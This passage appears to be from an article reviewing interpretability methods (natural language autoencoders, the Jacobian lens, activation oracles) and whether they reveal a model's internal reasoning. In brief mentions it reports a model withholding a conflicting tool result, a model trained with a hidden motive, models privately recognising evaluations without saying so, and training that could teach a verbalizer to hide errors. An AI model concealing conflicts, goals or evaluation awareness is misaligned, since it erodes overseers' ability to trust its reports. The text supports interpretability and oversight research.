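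Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend reading the text for themes and using other methods to check any hypothesis it suggests. In one case, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The NLA's text referred to Russian well before the reply, and even before the user mentioned vodka. This led the researchers to suspect a fault in the training data, where they found examples that paired prompts translated into English with untranslated replies.

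In another case, the researchers gave the model a simple calculation with the answer 491 and rigged a tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's text suggested that the model had worked out the answer before it used the tool. An attribution graph supported this, because features for "ends in 91" were already active while the model read the problem, and they outweighed the tool's result.

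Anthropic also gave NLAs to an automated investigator, which had to discover the hidden motive of a model that researchers had trained to misbehave. Without access to the training data, the investigator succeeded 12–15% of the time with NLAs and less than 3% of the time with other tools.

### Identifying a state and saying what it does

Šekrst and Geld object that reconstruction tests the wrong thing, because a description can identify an activation without correctly explaining what it does. In one of their examples, a description states that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first part, in which case the second could be false or missing without affecting the score.

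Šekrst and Geld also apply the argument to the Dallas question, where an intervention had shown that the model reached "Austin" through an internal state for Texas. They compare two descriptions of that state, "the state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State". If a reconstructor recovers only what the two have in common, which is Texas, both receive the same score, but in their view only the first explains how the model got from Dallas to its answer. They acknowledge that this is an idealization, because a real activation contains much more than Texas and the two phrases would not reconstruct it equally well.

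The example is not ideal, since "the state where Dallas is" doesn't mention Austin or say what the model does next. The running example gives a clearer contrast:

- The chain from A has reached C, and the network will now look for a rule that starts with C.
- The chain from A has reached C, but the network will ignore this and answer by spotting arrows.

At most one of these descriptions is true, and which one depends on the layers after the activation. But the reconstructor contains only the layers up to that point, and the training error is computed only from activations at that layer. If someone replaced all the later layers with different ones, the two descriptions would keep the same scores. So the score cannot measure whether a description is right about what the network does with the activation.

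Experimental evidence also suggests that text can identify an activation without describing it well. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) discusses a similar system that Chalnev built independently. Its descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple probes classified the same activations better.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, followed NLAs for a small model, Qwen3-8B, through 500 rounds of training. In one test, the model answered mathematics problems immediately, and a judge checked whether the NLA's text for each problem mentioned a plausible way to solve it. Scores rose sharply in the first 100 rounds and then declined, while reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the verbalizer may drop information useful to a reader if other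 information does more to reduce reconstruction error.

They also cite a finding that NLAs and several related methods did not help predict whether a change to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. This would disappoint people who saw such predictions as a test of explanation, but an activation may contain little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt.

NLA descriptions do contain information about the activations. Qwen3-8B usually guessed a writer's native language, or the period of a book, more accurately from these descriptions than from the original text. The model's activations evidently contained clues that it could not use when asked directly.

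A result from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues may answer the objection. When they deleted single claims from the descriptions, removing true ones harmed reconstruction more than removing false ones, though the difference was noisy. But Šekrst and Geld point out that all these claims were about the input text, not about what the model was doing with it. Removing false claims related to the topic also harmed reconstruction more than removing unrelated ones, as one would expect if the score rewards closeness rather than truth.

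The rabbit experiment is a better reply, and Šekrst and Geld accept that it shows the state affects the poem. They note that the evidence came from steering the model, not from the reconstruction score, and propose making steering a routine check. A researcher would edit each claim about what a state does, rebuild the activation, and steer the model with the difference. If the edit leaves the rebuilt activation unchanged, the claim remains unverified. Šekrst and Geld also want researchers to report claims that identify a state separately from claims about its role, and to report the rate of known errors.

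The objection therefore shows that a high FVE doesn't make a description a true explanation. It doesn't undermine the case studies, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues never rely on the score alone. Anthropic's announcement is more open to criticism because it describes the method as "turning Claude's thoughts into text", though it also warns that the text can be wrong.

Šekrst and Geld also complain that independent checks are hardest to find where people most want to use NLAs. One such use is detecting whether a model believes that it is being tested. The NLA's text suggested this in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model's own output never mentioned it. That share also tended to fall when researchers made the prompts more realistic, but a state that meant only "this prompt looks artificial" would produce the same pattern. Deduction is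 easier to check, because researchers can use the rules to predict what an edit should do.

### Words a model is ready to say

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, use a method that doesn't need a second model to write descriptions. They look for activations that tend to make the model say a particular word, either now or later. For each layer $\ell$, they calculate

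$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The fraction measures how much a small change in the activation at position $t$ changes the final layer's activation at the same position or a later one, $t'$. Averaging over many positions in 1,000 pieces of text removes effects specific to one context and leaves the general tendency to produce a word. Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ and then applying the model's usual last step for scoring tokens gives a ranked list of words. The researchers call this method the Jacobian lens.

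In one test, the researchers gave the model the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers, the lens showed "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, these swaps produced the predicted answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

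The "spider" direction might already contain some of the answer "8". If so, the swap would not show that the model uses the spider as an intermediate step. To test this, the researchers also swapped the answers directly. Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect earlier than swapping the answers, by about 17% of the network's depth, so the model seems to use the animal before it works out the number of legs.

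The model can also use the same internal word to answer different questions. Swapping "France" for "China" changed its answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Of 192 such swaps across different categories and questions, 76 gave the predicted answer, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. Deduction needs similar reuse, because once the network has derived B, it should be able to use B in every rule that requires it.

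These verbalizable representations make up a small part of the activations. Only about 25 of the word directions are meaningfully active at once, and together they account for at most 10% of the variance at any layer. Their share of the processing could be larger, because a small part of an activation can have a large effect.

Gurnee and colleagues measured that effect by finding the intermediate concepts with a different method and splitting each one into a verbalizable part and a remainder. Swapping the verbalizable part changed the answer as predicted in 61% of 90 questions, although that part held only about 10–15% of the variance. Swapping the remainder changed the answer as predicted in 28%, and this fell to 6% when the researchers stopped the change from spreading into the verbalizable part.

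Other tasks hardly depend on these representations. After reading a Spanish passage, the model named Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author who wrote in that language. When the researchers replaced its representation of "Spanish" with "French", it named Victor Hugo instead, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. A list of words from the lens would leave out whatever the model used to continue the passage. The basic lens also misses concepts that take more than one token to write.

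### Asking about activations

An activation oracle is a model that receives an activation and a question, such as "Is the model aware it is being evaluated?" Researchers train it on cases where they know the answer, for instance because the prompt told the model what topic to discuss. Asking a question is more direct than searching an NLA's text for a relevant remark, but the question can suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewording shifted their oracles' scores by up to 10%. One oracle confidently gave an irrelevant explanation about memorable brand names when asked about a query on bypassing electronic locks.

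Asking a model to describe its own computations would be simpler, but *LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning* reports that models generally have trouble doing this. Researchers trained models to sort lists, do two-hop look-ups and play games, including chess, in a single forward pass, then asked them to explain their moves and the rules. Like Claude's account of adding 36 and 59, these explanations come after the answer.

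### How close these methods come to a deduction

The nearest example comes from the Jacobian lens. Gurnee and colleagues gave Opus 4.5 the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, which it answered correctly without writing any steps. In the lens's output, 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the list at successively later layers. Activation patching confirmed that these layers mattered for the calculation. The lens therefore recovered the intermediate results of a computation in which each step depends on the one before.

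However, the list doesn't show how the model got from one number to the next. The reader works out from the prompt that 42 is twice 21. In the running example, a similar list might show B, C, D and E, which would suggest that the network followed one arrow at a time. The list would not show which rules the network used, or whether its "yes" depended on reaching E.

NLAs can express whole statements, but they are less reliable. In *Can activation verbalizers surface an internal chain of thought?* (2026), Hu and Greenblatt tested publicly available NLAs on mathematics problems that the models answered immediately. They concluded that the NLAs might reveal the reasoning, but not reliably. One of the best descriptions, for a problem about the slope of a line through two points, included the right formula, the intermediate value 14/7 and the answer, 2. Even this description may not record the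 model's working, because a verbalizer that can guess the problem and the answer from the activation can fill in the steps itself.

In another case, the NLA seemed to explain a mistake. The problem asked for the smallest number *n* for which 2ⁿ − 1 and 2ⁿ + 1 are both composite (not prime). The correct answer is 6, but Google's Gemma gave 561. The NLA described Gemma as looking for a "pseudoprime", a composite number that passes certain tests for primes, and 561 is a well-known one. When Hu and Greenblatt corrected the description and steered Gemma with the difference, it answered 6.

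A control weakens this evidence. Across 65 promising mistakes, steering with a correction to the problem's own description produced the right answer 11 times, and steering with a correction from another problem did so 10 times. Many of these answers were apparently so unstable that almost any steering could change them, so the check that Šekrst and Geld propose needs controls of this kind.

None of these results recovers a full deduction from stated rules. A standard NLA also reads only one layer, while a deduction may take place across several. Bazzani and Mossing's improved version reads 28 layers, but it is still trained to rebuild just one of them from the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that NLAs cannot currently reveal the algorithms a model uses.

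If a verbalizer did write out a deduction, someone could translate it into formulas for a prover to check, as with a chain of thought. They would first need to sort the fragments, because NLA descriptions can contradict themselves. Even a valid proof might come from the verbalizer and not from the network. The verbalizer is a language model, so it could solve the problem itself if the activation contains the five rules. The prover would then accept its proof of A→E even if the network had only detected arrows.

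An invalid step would be just as hard to interpret. If the text for the broken chain included the step "A leads to D", the verbalizer might have invented it or correctly reported the network's mistake. Using a prover to assign rewards in training would therefore be risky, because it would penalize a verbalizer for faithfully reporting a false intermediate conclusion, and so train it to hide the errors that researchers want to find. Bazzani and Mossing did reward true claims in training, with a language model as the judge, but they instructed the judge to give no credit or penalty for claims about the model's inner state. Even so, the descriptions became vague when they applied this reward throughout training, so they used it only for a short final phase.

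Logic is more useful here for predicting the results of edits. With an NLA, a researcher could make the swap proposed earlier by changing C to K in the sentence "the chain from A has reached C" and steering the network with the difference. The network should then answer "no". Changing C to D should leave the answer at "yes", because D→E is one of the rules. If both predictions held across many problems, and edits borrowed from unrelated problems had no such effect, that would be good evidence that the sentence describes a state the network uses in its deduction.
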